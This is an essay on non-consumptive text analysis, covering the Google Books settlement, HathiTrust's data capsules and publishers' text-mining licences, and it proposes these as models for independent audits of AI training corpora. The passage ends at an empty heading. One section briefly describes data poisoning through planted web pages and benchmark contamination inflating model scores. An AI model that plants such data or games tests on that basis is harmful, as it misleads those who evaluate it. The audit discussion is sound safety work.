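# Non-consumptive use in scholarly publishing as a model for auditing AI training data

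## Analysis without copies, and why outsiders want to inspect AI training data

Non-consumptive use is computer analysis of a text in which no person reads or takes away enough of it to replace the original. Research libraries and academic publishers rely on it for text and data mining, in which scholars run software over many copyrighted books or articles to find patterns, counts or facts. The scholar leaves with word counts, statistics and perhaps a few short quotations, while the copies stay with the custodian, whoever holds the texts and controls access to them.

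Companies that train AI models also hold large private collections of text, and outsiders have begun to ask what is in them. This raises a question that libraries faced first, which is whether someone can check the contents of a collection without receiving the text.

### The Google Books settlement

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan the print collections of the New York Public Library and the university libraries of Michigan, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. Google would index the text, show short "snippets" in search results, and give each library digital copies of its own books. As Manuel recounts in *The Google Library Project* (2009), Google let copyright holders opt out but did not ask their permission first. The Authors Guild sued in September 2005, and five publishers followed in October. The two sides proposed a settlement in 2008, which drew many objections, and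 filed a revised version in November 2009.

*Reliable Access to Massive Restricted Texts* (Peng and Plale, 2019) traces the term "non-consumptive research" to that revised version, the *Amended Settlement Agreement*. Section 1.93 of the agreement defines the term as "research in which computational analysis is performed on one or more Books". The definition excludes research in which someone reads or displays "substantial portions" of a book to understand its "intellectual content". The section lists five kinds of permitted work: improving page images and extracting their text, extracting information from the text, studying how language changes, automated translation, and indexing and search.

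The agreement also set rules for such research. Google's scans, except those that rightsholders removed or withdrew, would form a "research corpus". Up to two host sites in the United States would hold it, and Google could become a third with the approval of the Registry, a new body representing authors and publishers. Before starting, a researcher would have to file a research agenda, sign an agreement that made the researcher directly liable to the Registry, and provide a letter from an institution accepting responsibility for the work. The host site would then check whether the project was non-consumptive. A company could take part only if both the Registry and Google consented in writing.

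The drafters let researchers read protected text as far as their analysis reasonably required, and let reviewers who doubted a result read it to verify the finding. Nobody could use the corpus to read a book for its content. Researchers could show others only as much of the text as they needed to explain their results. A third party acceptable to both the Registry and the host would audit each host site regularly, but at most once a year.

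None of this took effect, because Judge Chin refused to approve the agreement in *Authors Guild v. Google Inc* (2011), writing that it "would simply go too far". The lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, but the settlement would have let Google exploit entire books without the copyright owners' permission. Research access was not the main dispute. Before the ruling, Sag (2011) observed in *The Google Book Settlement and the Fair Use Counterfactual* that the debate had already moved from the merits of digitisation to "commoditization and control".

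The term outlasted the deal, and the Association of Research Libraries included a principle on databases for non-consumptive research in its *Code of Best Practices in Fair Use for Academic and Research Libraries*. HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries and research institutions that runs a shared digital library, built a research service on the idea, including a locked virtual computer in which scholars can analyse books but not remove them. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) repeats the settlement's definition almost word for word, but with "expressive content" in place of "intellectual content".

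### Facts about a text

That change brings the definition into line with copyright law, which protects an author's expression but leaves ideas and facts, including facts about a text, free for anyone to use. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act explicitly excludes ideas from protection. Colman, Schultz and Sag, in *Brief of Digital Humanities and Law Scholars as Amici Curiae*, a 2012 court filing in support of HathiTrust, gave the example of *Moby Dick*, in which the word "whale" appears 1,119 times and "dinosaur" never appears. Anyone may publish those two numbers, because neither contains any of Melville's prose. The brief also reproduced a chart of how often authors wrote "the United States is" and "the United States are" between 1780 and 1900. Google had to digitise whole books to draw the chart, but it reproduces no sentences from them.

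The legal difficulty is that a computer cannot count the words in a book without first copying it. The scholars argued that the law should excuse such intermediate copying when the output infringes nothing, and US appeals courts later accepted copying for search and analysis as fair use, an exception to copyright. Using information taken from a work can still infringe, however. When a publisher produced a quiz book from facts about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, the court found infringement because the show's writers had invented those facts and the quiz repackaged them for the same audience.

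The term "non-consumptive" has two alternatives. Matthew Sag, a law professor, introduced "non-expressive use" in 2009, and Sag's page *Non-Expressive Use* explains it as copying for purposes that do not communicate a work's expression to any human reader. "Non-display uses" comes from the next clause of the settlement, section 1.94, and covers uses that do not show expression to the public. Hansen (2024), in *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses*, treats "non-expressive" and "non-consumptive" as two names for one idea, which is right for most purposes, though the three terms address different questions. "Non-expressive" is used to argue about when copying infringes. "Non-display" limits what the public sees but lets a company use the text internally, including for research and development. "Non-consumptive" describes how a researcher with access has to behave, so it is the natural starting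 point for an agreement with an auditor.

The legal idea also bears on how AI companies build their collections. Hansen argues that training a model on copyrighted text is a non-expressive use, while Sag says the theory is contested in the current lawsuits. Even if the theory holds, it only makes analysis lawful for someone who already has the text, and does not oblige a custodian to give anyone else access.

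### What a training corpus is

A training corpus is all the text and other data that a company, called the developer, uses to train an AI model. In the main phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it does, to improve the predictions. The material typically comes from web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, licensed archives and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. Later phases use much smaller sets, such as examples of good answers and records of which answers people preferred.

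Developers measure text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that large datasets contain trillions of tokens and commonly take up tens of terabytes. FineWeb, a public collection of English web text, takes up 45 terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 5,000 years to finish one trillion tokens. So an auditor will use software in any case, and the dispute over reading concerns the small share of documents that the software picks out.

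Size alone does not set AI training data apart from library collections. Peng and Plale describe a HathiTrust collection of 5.9 billion pages. At 300 words a page, that is more than two trillion tokens, though the largest training corpora are probably several times bigger.

"The training data" can mean at least three things. Raw data is everything the developer's web crawlers and suppliers bring in. Filtered data is what remains after software removes duplicates, spam, poor writing and any subjects the developer wants to keep out. The final training data is the mixture the model processes, in which some sources may appear several times and others only in part. An auditor who searches the raw data may find a dangerous document that never reached the model. An auditor who sees only the final mixture can confirm that the document is missing but cannot tell whether the filter caught it or the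 crawler never found it. Testing a claim that filtering works requires both the raw and the filtered data.

### What an auditor might ask

An auditor, here a person or body independent of the developer, could investigate many questions about a training corpus. Four of them directly concern safety.

An auditor may want to know whether the corpus holds dangerous biological or cyber knowledge, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily or working code for breaking into computer systems. A keyword search will turn up candidates, but also textbooks, news reports and advice on defence, and telling them apart usually means understanding what a passage teaches. An auditor who reads a passage to find out whether it would help someone grow a pathogen is reading for its intellectual content, which the 2009 settlement ruled out as a purpose. HathiTrust's 2017 policy, under which a portion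 revealing only factual information does not substitute for the original expression, is less restrictive for such an auditor.

An auditor may want to know whether a training dataset holds illegal images, above all images of child sexual abuse. Software can compare a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, so nobody needs to look at the pictures to find known material, and the auditor mostly needs a count. Removing the images afterwards can reveal where they are. Reuel and colleagues discuss LAION-5B, a public dataset that consists of web addresses and descriptions of images. If its maintainers delete the addresses of harmful images, anyone who compares the old version with the new one gets a list of where to find them. An audit report that identified individual files would create the same risk.

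A third question is whether anyone has planted documents in the corpus. Much of the text comes from the open web, so someone who wants to influence a future model can publish pages where crawlers will collect them, which researchers call data poisoning. Planted text is hard to search for because the auditor may not know what it looks like. Reuel and colleagues suggest attaching cryptographic checksums, short codes computed from the data, so that users can confirm that a dataset still matches the original. A checksum would expose later tampering, but not a document planted before the checksum was computed.

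The last question is whether a model has trained on the tests that developers and others use to grade it. Many of these tests are public, and a model that has trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI and Meta searched their own training data for test questions for two earlier models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and reported how scores differed between questions that might have leaked and questions that had not. Outsiders, who lack access to the training data, have had to use other methods. Reuel and colleagues report that one group wrote new questions to match a popular mathematics test and found that some models scored much lower on them. Another test, BIG-bench, includes a unique string of characters in its files so that copies are easy to find in training data, but this fails when someone copies the questions without the string.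 An auditor with access to the corpus could search for the questions directly.

Outsiders can also try to infer a model's training data from its behavior. Reuel and colleagues list several methods for doing this but judge that they lack robustness, which is a large part of the case for examining the data itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups training data with source code and internal documents as "outside-the-box" access, and describes access to it as "currently highly limited". Reuel and colleagues explain why developers hold back: the data is expensive to assemble, it may contain trade secrets and personal information, and its copyright status is unclear. In some cases a developer might also have to reveal that it knowingly trained on illegally collected material, a concern libraries do not normally have about their own collections.

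### Three views

People who agree that someone should check the data may disagree about how, and some doubt that outsiders should have access at all. Some would adapt the library arrangement so that auditors send their questions or code to the developer, whose computers run them on the private data and release only approved results. Others think this gives auditors too little, because they can't interpret a count of suspicious documents without reading a fair number of them, and they can't write a search for a danger they haven't thought of. A third group would keep the data closed, arguing that access puts trade secrets and personal information at risk and that a good audit would produce a guide to the most dangerous documents in the collection. These groups disagree partly about how much reading an audit needs and partly about harm. Copyright leaves facts about a text free, but a developer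 may want to hide facts about its training corpus from competitors, such as how much of it is computer code. The comparison with libraries can also be challenged, because training has already used the text to build a model, which may be able to reproduce some of it. The settlement would have sent a third party to inspect the host sites, whereas an AI developer would be both the custodian of the data and the subject of the audit. HathiTrust also set out to open its collection to researchers, while no one yet has a general duty to let an auditor into a training corpus.

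## How the HathiTrust Research Center let scholars analyse books they could not copy

The HathiTrust Research Center, which Indiana University and the University of Illinois hosted for the HathiTrust partnership, is the fullest working example of non-consumptive use. From 2018 until 30 September 2026, it let scholars run software over millions of copyrighted books that they could not take away. It had no licences from the books' authors or publishers and relied instead on fair use, particularly two rulings from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

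### Why copying whole books was fair use

Thirteen universities announced HathiTrust in October 2008 as a shared library for Google's scans of their books. Authors and authors' associations sued over three uses of the scans, and by the time the Second Circuit decided *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the library held more than ten million works. Anyone could search the full text for a word, but the results gave only page numbers and the number of hits on each page. Readers who were blind or otherwise unable to use print could get whole books through a member library. Libraries could also make a new copy of a book they had owned and lost, if they could not buy one at a fair price. The court held that search and access for disabled readers were fair use, and sent the question of replacement copies back to the lower court.

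American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the new use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. On the first factor, the appeals court called a searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. Authors do not write books so that people can run word searches on them, and the search results, a list of page numbers, look nothing like the pages. The appeals court also corrected the trial judge for giving weight to the library's "invaluable" contribution to knowledge, because a use can be valuable without being transformative.

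In judging the amount taken, the court asked whether HathiTrust had copied more than it needed. HathiTrust had copied every word of every book, but a full-text search needs the full text. The court accepted its four sets of copies on the same reasoning, since the second server shared the traffic and two encrypted tapes guarded against disaster. In judging harm to the market, the court counted only sales lost because the new use replaces the book. The plaintiffs said they might one day have sold licences for searching, but the court did not count that loss because a search result does not replace a book.

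The authors also feared that hackers would steal the collection. The court relied on evidence about HathiTrust's security, including locked racks that nine people had keys to, biometric sensors at the doors, and software that cut off anyone who went through pages suspiciously fast. The court left room for a future claim on different facts, so a custodian that guarded its copies badly could have a weaker case.

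The second ruling concerned Google. In 2013 Judge Chin, who had rejected the settlement two years earlier, decided that Google's scanning was fair use, and the Second Circuit upheld this in 2015. Google was a harder case than HathiTrust because it is a commercial company and because it showed readers some of the text. A snippet was usually an eighth of a page. Google showed at most three for each search term in a book, and it permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. The authors' lawyers hired researchers who spent weeks trying to extract as much of their clients' books as they could. They got less than 16% of any book, mostly in scattered fragments. Judge Leval, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the amount the public can see matters more than the amount copied. He added that a coherent block of 16% would have raised "a very different question".

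Leval also explained why Google had reason to show some text. Someone looking for books about Einstein's theories may find one that uses the name 39 times, and only a snippet will show that Einstein is the author's cat. An auditor who has only a count of suspicious documents has the same problem. Google turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines may be all the reader wants. A short set of instructions for making something dangerous is more like a recipe than a novel, so even a snippet could reveal too much.

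The research center went on to give scholars access to the full text of copyrighted books inside a locked computer, which neither case had tested. The 2014 ruling covered a search tool that displayed no text. The 2015 opinion went somewhat further, describing text mining as one of the benefits of Google's scans and approving a tool that charts how often words appear over time. The center's service was a reasonable extension of both rulings.

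### Web tools and word counts

The center offered three kinds of access, and the easiest was a set of tools on its website. A scholar compiled a list of volumes, called a workset, and ran the center's own programs on it. Another tool, HathiTrust+Bookworm, charted word use over time. The center checked each tool before putting it online to make sure its results could not expose a substantial part of any book, so nobody had to review the results individually. The tools were quick and safe, but scholars could ask only the questions that the designers had provided for.

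The second way to analyse the books was through Extracted Features, a dataset that anyone could download and use on their own computer. The center's software counted how many times each word appeared on each page, labelled the words by part of speech, and added catalogue information about the book. The dataset doesn't record the order of words within a page, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same counts. Leval had made a similar point about copyright when he wrote that a tool that revealed every word of a book in alphabetical order would be a poor substitute for the book.

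The center started with books whose text was already public. HathiTrust Research Center's *Release of Feature Extraction (alpha version)* covered nearly 68 million pages from 250,178 volumes. The center presented it as a step towards research on copyrighted works, because the counts were "not sufficient to reconstruct the text itself". In December 2016 the center published features from the entire corpus, as infoDOCKET's *A New and Significantly Expanded Release of HathiTrust Research Center Extracted Features* (2016) reported. HathiTrust Research Center's *Extracted Features* describes a later version that represents 17.1 million volumes, including books still in copyright. Its licence lets anyone reuse and share the data if they give credit. Layne-Worthey, Downie and colleagues' *Illuminating the large-scale digital library with TORCHLITE from the HathiTrust Research Center* (2026) introduced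 another enlarged release in March of the center's last year.

Scholars have done substantial research with word counts alone. Collections as Data, a library project, gives the example of Ted Underwood of the University of Illinois, who used them to classify more than 800,000 volumes page by page. His software sorted pages into fiction, poetry, drama, nonfiction prose and "paratext", such as title pages and indexes. He then produced a dataset of word counts by genre and year for 1700 to 1922. This works because a page's overall vocabulary reflects its genre, but counts are much less useful when the answer depends on what one passage means.

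### A project inside a data capsule

Scholars who needed the words in their original order, or who wanted to run their own programs, used a data capsule, a virtual computer that ran on the center's machines and that the scholar operated remotely. According to the HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Environment*, the center built the prototype between 2011 and 2015 with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and extended it from 2016 to 2018 with a Mellon grant.

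A historian at a member university who wanted to study how American novels since 1950 describe doctors would first open an account and request a research capsule. She could choose up to 10 virtual processors, 20 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, which is modest for work on millions of books. She also had to describe her project and the results she expected to take away, and reviewers would refer to that description when she asked to export anything.

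A new capsule could reach only books that were out of copyright. To reach the rest, a scholar had to tick a box requesting the full corpus, and a human then reviewed her application. According to the HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Tutorials*, the reviewer checked that she belonged to a member institution and that her request showed "serious research intentions". She could share the capsule with up to five colleagues, but if it had access to the full corpus, the center had to approve each one. The center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* also limited her to non-commercial use and allowed the center to review what she did inside the capsule. A firm that charges for audits would probably not have qualified.

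The capsule started in what the center called maintenance mode, with normal internet access. The historian could install software and bring in her own data, such as a list of prize-winning novels, but could not reach the HathiTrust books. When her programs were ready, she switched to secure mode, which gave the capsule access to the corpus and restricted its network access. She could then fetch the volumes on her list with a single command. She worked through a window showing the capsule's desktop and could not copy and paste between that window and her own computer.

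She had to save her work in a storage area called the secure volume, because anything she left elsewhere in secure mode disappeared when she switched back to maintenance mode. The secure volume was invisible in maintenance mode, so the capsule never had access to the books and the open internet at the same time. Even if one of her programs contained code meant to send text to an outside server, it could not send text from the books, because it could reach the server only when the books were unavailable. This let the center accept software that it had not written or inspected. She could still photograph her screen or type out a page by hand, and the center's only protections against that were the agreement she had signed and its right to review her activity.

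With the novels in place, she might run a program that finds each mention of a doctor and scores the surrounding sentence as admiring or hostile. She would need to read a sample of those sentences to check the scores, and the policy allowed that. She would then move her table of results to the secure volume and ask the center to release it, with a short text file explaining each column.

HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Specifications and Usage Guide* describes how the center released results. The system could not process a request over 67 megabytes. If the results totalled more than one megabyte, the center held them back until it had discussed them with the historian. A megabyte of plain text is about the length of a long novel, so size was a useful warning sign. The center then reviewed the files, by hand or with software. If it approved them, the historian received an email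 and had two weeks to download them. Anyone unsure whether a planned result would pass could send in a sample file before starting the work.

### What counted as a safe result

The HathiTrust Research Center's 2017 policy governed both reading and exports. Its central term, "substantial portion", means enough of a volume, in quality or quantity, to substitute for access to the book's expressive content. The policy contains no word limit or percentage, and its examples of acceptable exports come with a note that they are not thresholds. Leaving out a number makes some sense, since ten lines are a trivial part of a novel and may be a whole poem, but scholars had to guess what counted as a substantial portion.

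Inside the capsule, a scholar could look at particular passages to verify or evaluate results, to develop and improve a program, or to choose short quotations for a publication. She could not simply read a novel there, because a capsule "is not a reading app". The rule thus depended on why she was reading. A reviewer could see which files she had opened but would have had to infer the reason.

Exports had to be in a form that people can read, such as plain text, because a reviewer cannot judge a file without seeing its contents. The usage guide also barred binary files, which only a program can interpret, and encrypted files. This rule bears on whether a trained model could ever leave a capsule.

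The policy lists several kinds of results that scholars could take out. The simplest are word counts. Topic models are lists of words that tend to occur together. The policy's example includes "strata", "beds" and "rocks", and evidently comes from books on geology. Scholars could also take out names of people, short sequences of words, and statistical summaries, such as a table comparing each book's real author with a program's guess. In the policy's sample table, the program attributes one of Dickens's books to Austen. The policy also allowed keywords in context, which are lines showing a chosen word with a few words on either side. These lines are excerpts from the books and may contain protected expression.

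The center allowed these exports only if, as far as it knew, nobody could easily process the data into a substantial portion of a book or combine the excerpts to reveal one. Files of the same kind can differ in how much they reveal. A list of two-word phrases reveals little, but anyone with a complete list of overlapping ten-word phrases can chain them back into the original. The test also gets harder to apply over time, because a scholar could request different excerpts every week, and each request might look harmless alone.

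The policy made scholars responsible for judging whether their research was fair use, but the center could refuse any release, in whole or in part. If they disagreed over what a "substantial portion" was, the terms of use gave the center the final say and offered no appeal. That is tolerable when a custodian wants the research to succeed and has no stake in the findings.

The center's policy allows short excerpts, but its usage guide prohibits files containing any text scanned from the books. A scholar who needed to publish examples could not tell from these documents which rule the reviewers would apply, and would have had to ask. The policy, the guide and the terms document the rules well, but they do not report how many exports the center refused or whether any text leaked, so they provide little evidence of how well the rules worked.

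### Opening the whole collection

For years the capsules held only books that were out of copyright. The center made a small exception in the second round of a competitive support programme, when it first accepted proposals for work on copyrighted books and chose four projects. In September 2018 it opened the complete corpus of 16.7 million items to scholars for analysis, which HathiTrust (2018) credited to both the court rulings and the new policy. Anyone could use the web tools and Extracted Features on copyrighted books, but only people at member institutions, then numbering more than 140, could work on those books in a capsule.

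In *MajinBook*, Mazières and Poibeau (2025) complained that the capsule takes longer to learn than ordinary tools, and that a closed environment holds back methods which researchers would otherwise develop together on open data. They also complained that the collection favours the holdings of large research universities and contains scanning errors. As an alternative, they built a catalogue of more than 539,000 English-language books around "shadow libraries", websites such as Library Genesis that distribute books in defiance of copyright. Their work shows that strict controls will lead some researchers to use collections that have none, but the views of two researchers presenting a rival resource do not show that most users were unhappy.

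### The closure

Mazières and Poibeau also worried that the center was about to lose its funding with no confirmed successor. In July 2024, HathiTrust retired an older service that let users' programs retrieve some of its content, citing low use and possible security problems. In its notice of the change, HathiTrust named the research center among the "more robust" services that had since become available (HathiTrust, 2024). That October, its executive director, Mike Furlough, told members that HathiTrust would stop funding the center at the end of 2026.

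In a message published by HathiTrust (2024), Furlough traced the decision to a review of HathiTrust's strategy and consultations with the center and the Board of Governors. Furlough gave two main reasons. Many member libraries had rarely used the center, so the money they contributed mostly benefited a small number of researchers elsewhere. The center had also grown around researcher-led projects, supported by a mix of outside grants, donated resources and HathiTrust's own money, and Furlough no longer thought this arrangement suitable. HathiTrust preferred to spend on new technologies that would improve the library for all its users. Furlough praised the center's work on lawful analysis of copyrighted books and did not mention a leak, a lawsuit or any doubt about fair use.

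The HathiTrust Research Center's *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* set 30 September 2026 as the last day for capsules, the web algorithms and user logins. A notice on the center's website confirms that services have ended and accounts no longer exist. Bookworm was to continue at the University of Illinois, and the derived datasets, including Extracted Features, were to move to HathiTrust or another host. The center is due to close formally at the end of December.

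The two universities are losing HathiTrust's data as well as the money. HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ* described the capsules as the only way to use its copyrighted books in computational analysis, and said that the full corpus would not be available through the two universities after 2026. The universities hoped to continue their research and might have survived the loss of money by finding another funder, but they would still have needed HathiTrust's agreement to keep access to the data.

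The court rulings protected HathiTrust against authors who wanted to stop the copying, but gave researchers no claim against HathiTrust when it decided to stop the service. Access lasted as long as HathiTrust was willing to provide it and its members were willing to pay. HathiTrust gave almost two years' notice, and the center promised tutorials on saving results, but a scholar who analysed copyrighted novels in a capsule and published a finding can no longer rerun the analysis there, and neither can a critic who doubts it.

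Extracted Features is in a better position because anyone who downloaded the counts still has them, and the licence allows them to share copies, whatever HathiTrust or the universities do next. This is a good argument for putting as much data as possible into a form that can be safely released. An auditor who needs to check a developer's claims every year would still need continuing access to the text, and should want the funding and length of that access settled before starting.

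### The successor project

On 27 August 2026, about a month before the capsules closed, HathiTrust announced a five-year, $5 million grant from the Mellon Foundation for a project called Transparent Books. Its partners are Northeastern University Library and Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to benefit the public. *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The partners plan to use AI to improve HathiTrust's catalogue and search, and to supply text and images from books "at scale" for academic and non-commercial work, including text mining and building specialised language models.

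The project grew out of two years of planning, which Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* summarised in April 2026. The people consulted consistently asked for programmatic bulk access for academic and nonprofit researchers, and the report suggested HathiTrust as a natural partner. It also noted that the terms of the Google Books project have sometimes limited the services libraries could offer later. Scholars using HathiTrust depended on an organisation whose libraries depend in part on old contracts with Google, which scanned their books.

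Transparent Books may give scholars more access than the capsules, since its stated aim is to provide text for research and not only a place to analyse it. But the announcement mentions neither capsules nor export review, and gives no date for opening a service. The grant averages $1 million a year and also has to cover the catalogue and search work. One goal is to develop services that cover their own costs, which the center never managed to do.

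For now, scholars can still ask HathiTrust for some datasets. As Penn Libraries (2026) described the process in September, a researcher identifies the data, submits a project outline, and signs an agreement if HathiTrust approves. The transition FAQ describes these datasets as public-domain material, so someone who wants to study how novels since 1950 describe doctors will mostly have to rely on word counts.

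## How journal publishers license text mining

HathiTrust relied on fair use, so scholars could analyse its books without the authors' permission. For journal articles, a university's subscription contract with the publisher usually sets out whether staff and students may mine them. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, calls this a "license-based approach" in *Text and data mining*. An auditor examining a company's training corpus would probably also work under a contract, and the publishers' terms show what a custodian asks for when it drafts the rules.

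Researchers at a subscribing university can already read every article they want to mine. Publishers worry about bulk copying, because someone who downloads a million articles could give them away or build a rival database. AI developers, by contrast, usually object to outsiders reading their training text at all.

### Elsevier's terms

Elsevier announced its text mining policy in January 2014, and *Elsevier's policy on Text and Data Mining* (Murray-Rust, 2014) reproduced it for a mailing list on content mining. Faculty, researchers, staff and students at subscribing universities could mine articles for non-commercial purposes. Companies had to ask for a separate deal, and Elsevier considered requests from non-subscribers case by case. Those categories still apply, so a firm that charges for audits would have to negotiate with Elsevier.

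Signing up to mine Elsevier's journals has become easier. In March 2014, LIBER, the association of European research libraries, described the original process in its *Response to Elsevier's text and data mining policy*. The university had to amend its contract, and each researcher then had to register, describe the project and accept a further licence online. LIBER objected that it was "not the job of a publisher to control, monitor and vet" university research. Elsevier now says in its *Text and data mining FAQs* that registration takes a few minutes and that researchers receive a personal access key automatically.

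Elsevier requires all mining to go through its application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data in a fixed format, and bans automated downloading from its ordinary website. It says bulk downloads could slow the site for "millions of human readers and dozens of text miners". LIBER replied that open-access publishers, whose sites anyone can crawl, had found the extra load negligible.

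Peter Murray-Rust, a Cambridge chemist who had spent years arguing with Elsevier over mining, objected more broadly in *Content-mining; Why do Publishers insist on APIs and forbid screen scraping?* (2015) that the publisher decides what the API returns and researchers cannot tell whether the results are complete. The publisher can also log every request and learn what a researcher is looking for. Murray-Rust gave no evidence that Elsevier had altered results to suit itself, though one user complained that the API often returned only an article's bibliographic details when the website offered the full text. Control over results and the ability to log requests would matter more if the company running the interface were the one being audited.

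In 2014 Elsevier let researchers download up to 10,000 articles a week from ScienceDirect, its article database. The company said the following year that the database held 11 million items, so downloading all of them at that rate would have taken about 21 years. Elsevier has since dropped the fixed cap, but it still limits the rate of requests and can deactivate any access key if it believes the use is abusive or is affecting its systems.

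Elsevier lets researchers quote up to 200 characters (about 30 words) of an article in their results. That leaves room for a statistical result but not for a description of how a laboratory ran an experiment. LIBER warned that the limit could lead researchers to misrepresent what they quoted. Elsevier says the limit has been enough for most researchers and invites anyone who needs more to ask. The current *Elsevier Text and Data Mining (TDM) License* excludes the matched term from the count and requires a link to the article.

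The 2014 policy also required researchers to publish their results under a Creative Commons licence that barred commercial reuse. LIBER pointed out that the results of mining are often facts, so the contract gave Elsevier control that copyright law did not. Elsevier now claims no copyright in the results and says researchers may commercialise their own findings. The licence still requires researchers to attach a notice allowing only non-commercial use when they distribute their outputs, although the FAQs connect that notice with sharing parts of the articles. Nobody may use the material to replicate or compete with Elsevier's products.

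Under the original terms, researchers had to delete the articles after use and could not share them. LIBER said this made it impossible to reproduce the results. The current licence still forbids researchers to "substantially or systematically" retain the dataset, but the FAQs allow a private copy for archiving, peer review, funding requirements or ethics checks. Researchers may also publish a list of the articles' identifiers so that another subscriber can download the same set. Deletion is hard to enforce. Samberg advises librarians in *Deletion Requirements* that a library typically does not control its researchers' computers and cannot make sure that they have deleted anything.

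### Springer Nature and local copies

*Text and data mining at Springer Nature* says that researchers at subscribing universities can download articles directly from the publisher's website for non-commercial mining, without using an API, at one request per second. That is up to 86,400 requests a day, more than eight times what Elsevier used to allow in a week, although Springer Nature asks researchers to keep downloads reasonable. Its mining API handles 150 requests a minute but costs extra.

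Springer Nature has stricter rules for handling the articles afterwards. Researchers must keep them on a secure internal server, closed to third parties, and only for as long as the project lasts. Its *Additional terms for API users* require researchers to destroy their copies when the university's mining licence ends. They also forbid mining on behalf of a third party unless the university's licence allows it. This restriction would apply if a regulator hired a university laboratory to check the journals.

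Elsevier and Springer Nature let researchers hold full copies on their own machines, where they could read or leak them, so neither arrangement is strictly non-consumptive. A HathiTrust capsule made copying technically difficult, whereas the two publishers rely on a promise from researchers and on their power to cut off access. William & Mary Libraries list other vendors, including EBSCO and the news database Factiva, whose licences with the library allow no mining.

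### Services that keep the text on their own machines

ProQuest, which sells access to newspapers, dissertations and journals, runs a hosted service called TDM Studio that works more like the capsule. Researchers build a collection from material their university subscribes to and ProQuest has cleared for mining. They can analyse it with their own code and bring in data from elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon University Libraries tell users in *Text and Data Mining with TDM Studio* that they can export tables, charts and other derived data, but not full text or anything that could be used to reconstruct it.

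Carnegie Mellon's limit on exports is 15 megabytes a week, while George Mason University's *ProQuest TDM Studio* gives a limit of 30. Fifteen megabytes of plain text would hold hundreds of articles, so the size limit alone gives little protection. ProQuest's *Supplemental Terms of Use* (2020) give more by allowing researchers to export summaries and factual extracts only if nobody could reasonably treat them as a substitute for reading the story. By November 2024, ProQuest had added a restriction on trained models. Under its *Supplemental Terms of Use* (2024), certain publishers, including Dow Jones, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, forbid researchers to export any model trained on their content.

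ITHAKA, the nonprofit behind the journal library JSTOR, began building a similar service called Constellate in 2019 and closed it on 1 July 2025. ITHAKA's *Constellate* (2025) reports 11,954 accounts and 23,152 sessions in its online coding environment, or about two sessions per account, which suggests that many people did not stay long. ITHAKA found that enthusiastic individuals did not bring in enough paying institutions, that free alternatives competed with the service, and that a sale usually took 12 to 18 months. JSTOR now provides full text for research projects through a support process (Kirchhoff, 2025, *New JSTOR Text Analysis Support Process Available*). The HathiTrust Research Center, which also had too few active member libraries, ended its services 15 months later.

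### The Hartgerink dispute

In 2015 Chris Hartgerink, a statistician and doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, was downloading psychology articles to check them for errors and signs of fabricated data. He used statcheck, a program he had helped develop, which searches articles for results in psychology's standard format, such as "t(85) = 2.86, p = .005". The last number, the p-value, is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Statcheck recalculates the p-value from the other numbers and flags any mismatch. Hartgerink's *688,112 Statistical Results* (2016) gives an invented example in which an article reports a p-value below .001 but the program calculates 0.66, so the supposedly strong finding is not significant.

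Tilburg subscribed to ScienceDirect, and Hartgerink had written a program to download articles from its website. Techdirt's *Elsevier Says Downloading And Content-Mining Licensed Copies Of Research Papers* quotes his account of what followed. He limited the program to nine papers a minute and collected about 30 gigabytes in ten days. Roughly two weeks after he started, Elsevier notified the university that he was violating its contract and that his downloading "could be considered stealing of content". His librarian told him to stop or Elsevier would cut off ScienceDirect for the whole university, and he stopped immediately.

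Alicia Wise, Elsevier's director of access and policy, replied under his blog post that the company was happy for him to mine its articles through the API, but not by scraping the website. Wise wrote that the API let Elsevier serve miners without interrupting its human readers. ScienceDirect served millions of researchers and shared its infrastructure with other Elsevier products. Wikipedia and Twitter also used APIs for heavy traffic. Elsevier took part in a joint service for people who wanted to mine several publishers at once, run by Crossref, an organisation that registers article identifiers.

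Hartgerink turned down the offer. He told his university's newspaper, Univers, that writing a program and accepting an agreement for each publisher would take too long (*PhD student stops research because of Elsevier conflict*). He also objected to the non-commercial licence on his results and to needing Elsevier's approval to mine images.

Elsevier's point about server load is weak in this case, since Hartgerink's downloads averaged about 35 kilobytes a second. It better supports a general rule, because many careless users could strain the servers. Publishers also cannot easily tell from traffic whether a downloader is a student or someone using a stolen password, and Hartgerink reports that they had warned the library about such theft. But Elsevier still insisted that he use the API after it knew who he was and what he was doing.

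Wiley, another large publisher, stopped him too. His list of journals fell from 1,011 to 461. His original sample, which included Elsevier and Wiley, had about 900,000 articles, but he ended up mining 167,318 articles from four other publishers. He extracted 688,112 statistical results and posted a report on each of the 50,845 articles with results to PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss published papers. Each report included a warning that someone still had to inspect the flagged errors by hand. He released the dataset for anyone to use for any purpose, which Elsevier's terms would not have allowed.

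Nothing in the record suggests that Elsevier wanted to hide errors in its journals, and it had offered him another way to access its articles. But his dataset doesn't show how common errors are in the journals of the two publishers that stopped him. An audit of AI training data could have the same gap if a developer could choose which auditors' methods to accept.

### Where the law overrides the contract

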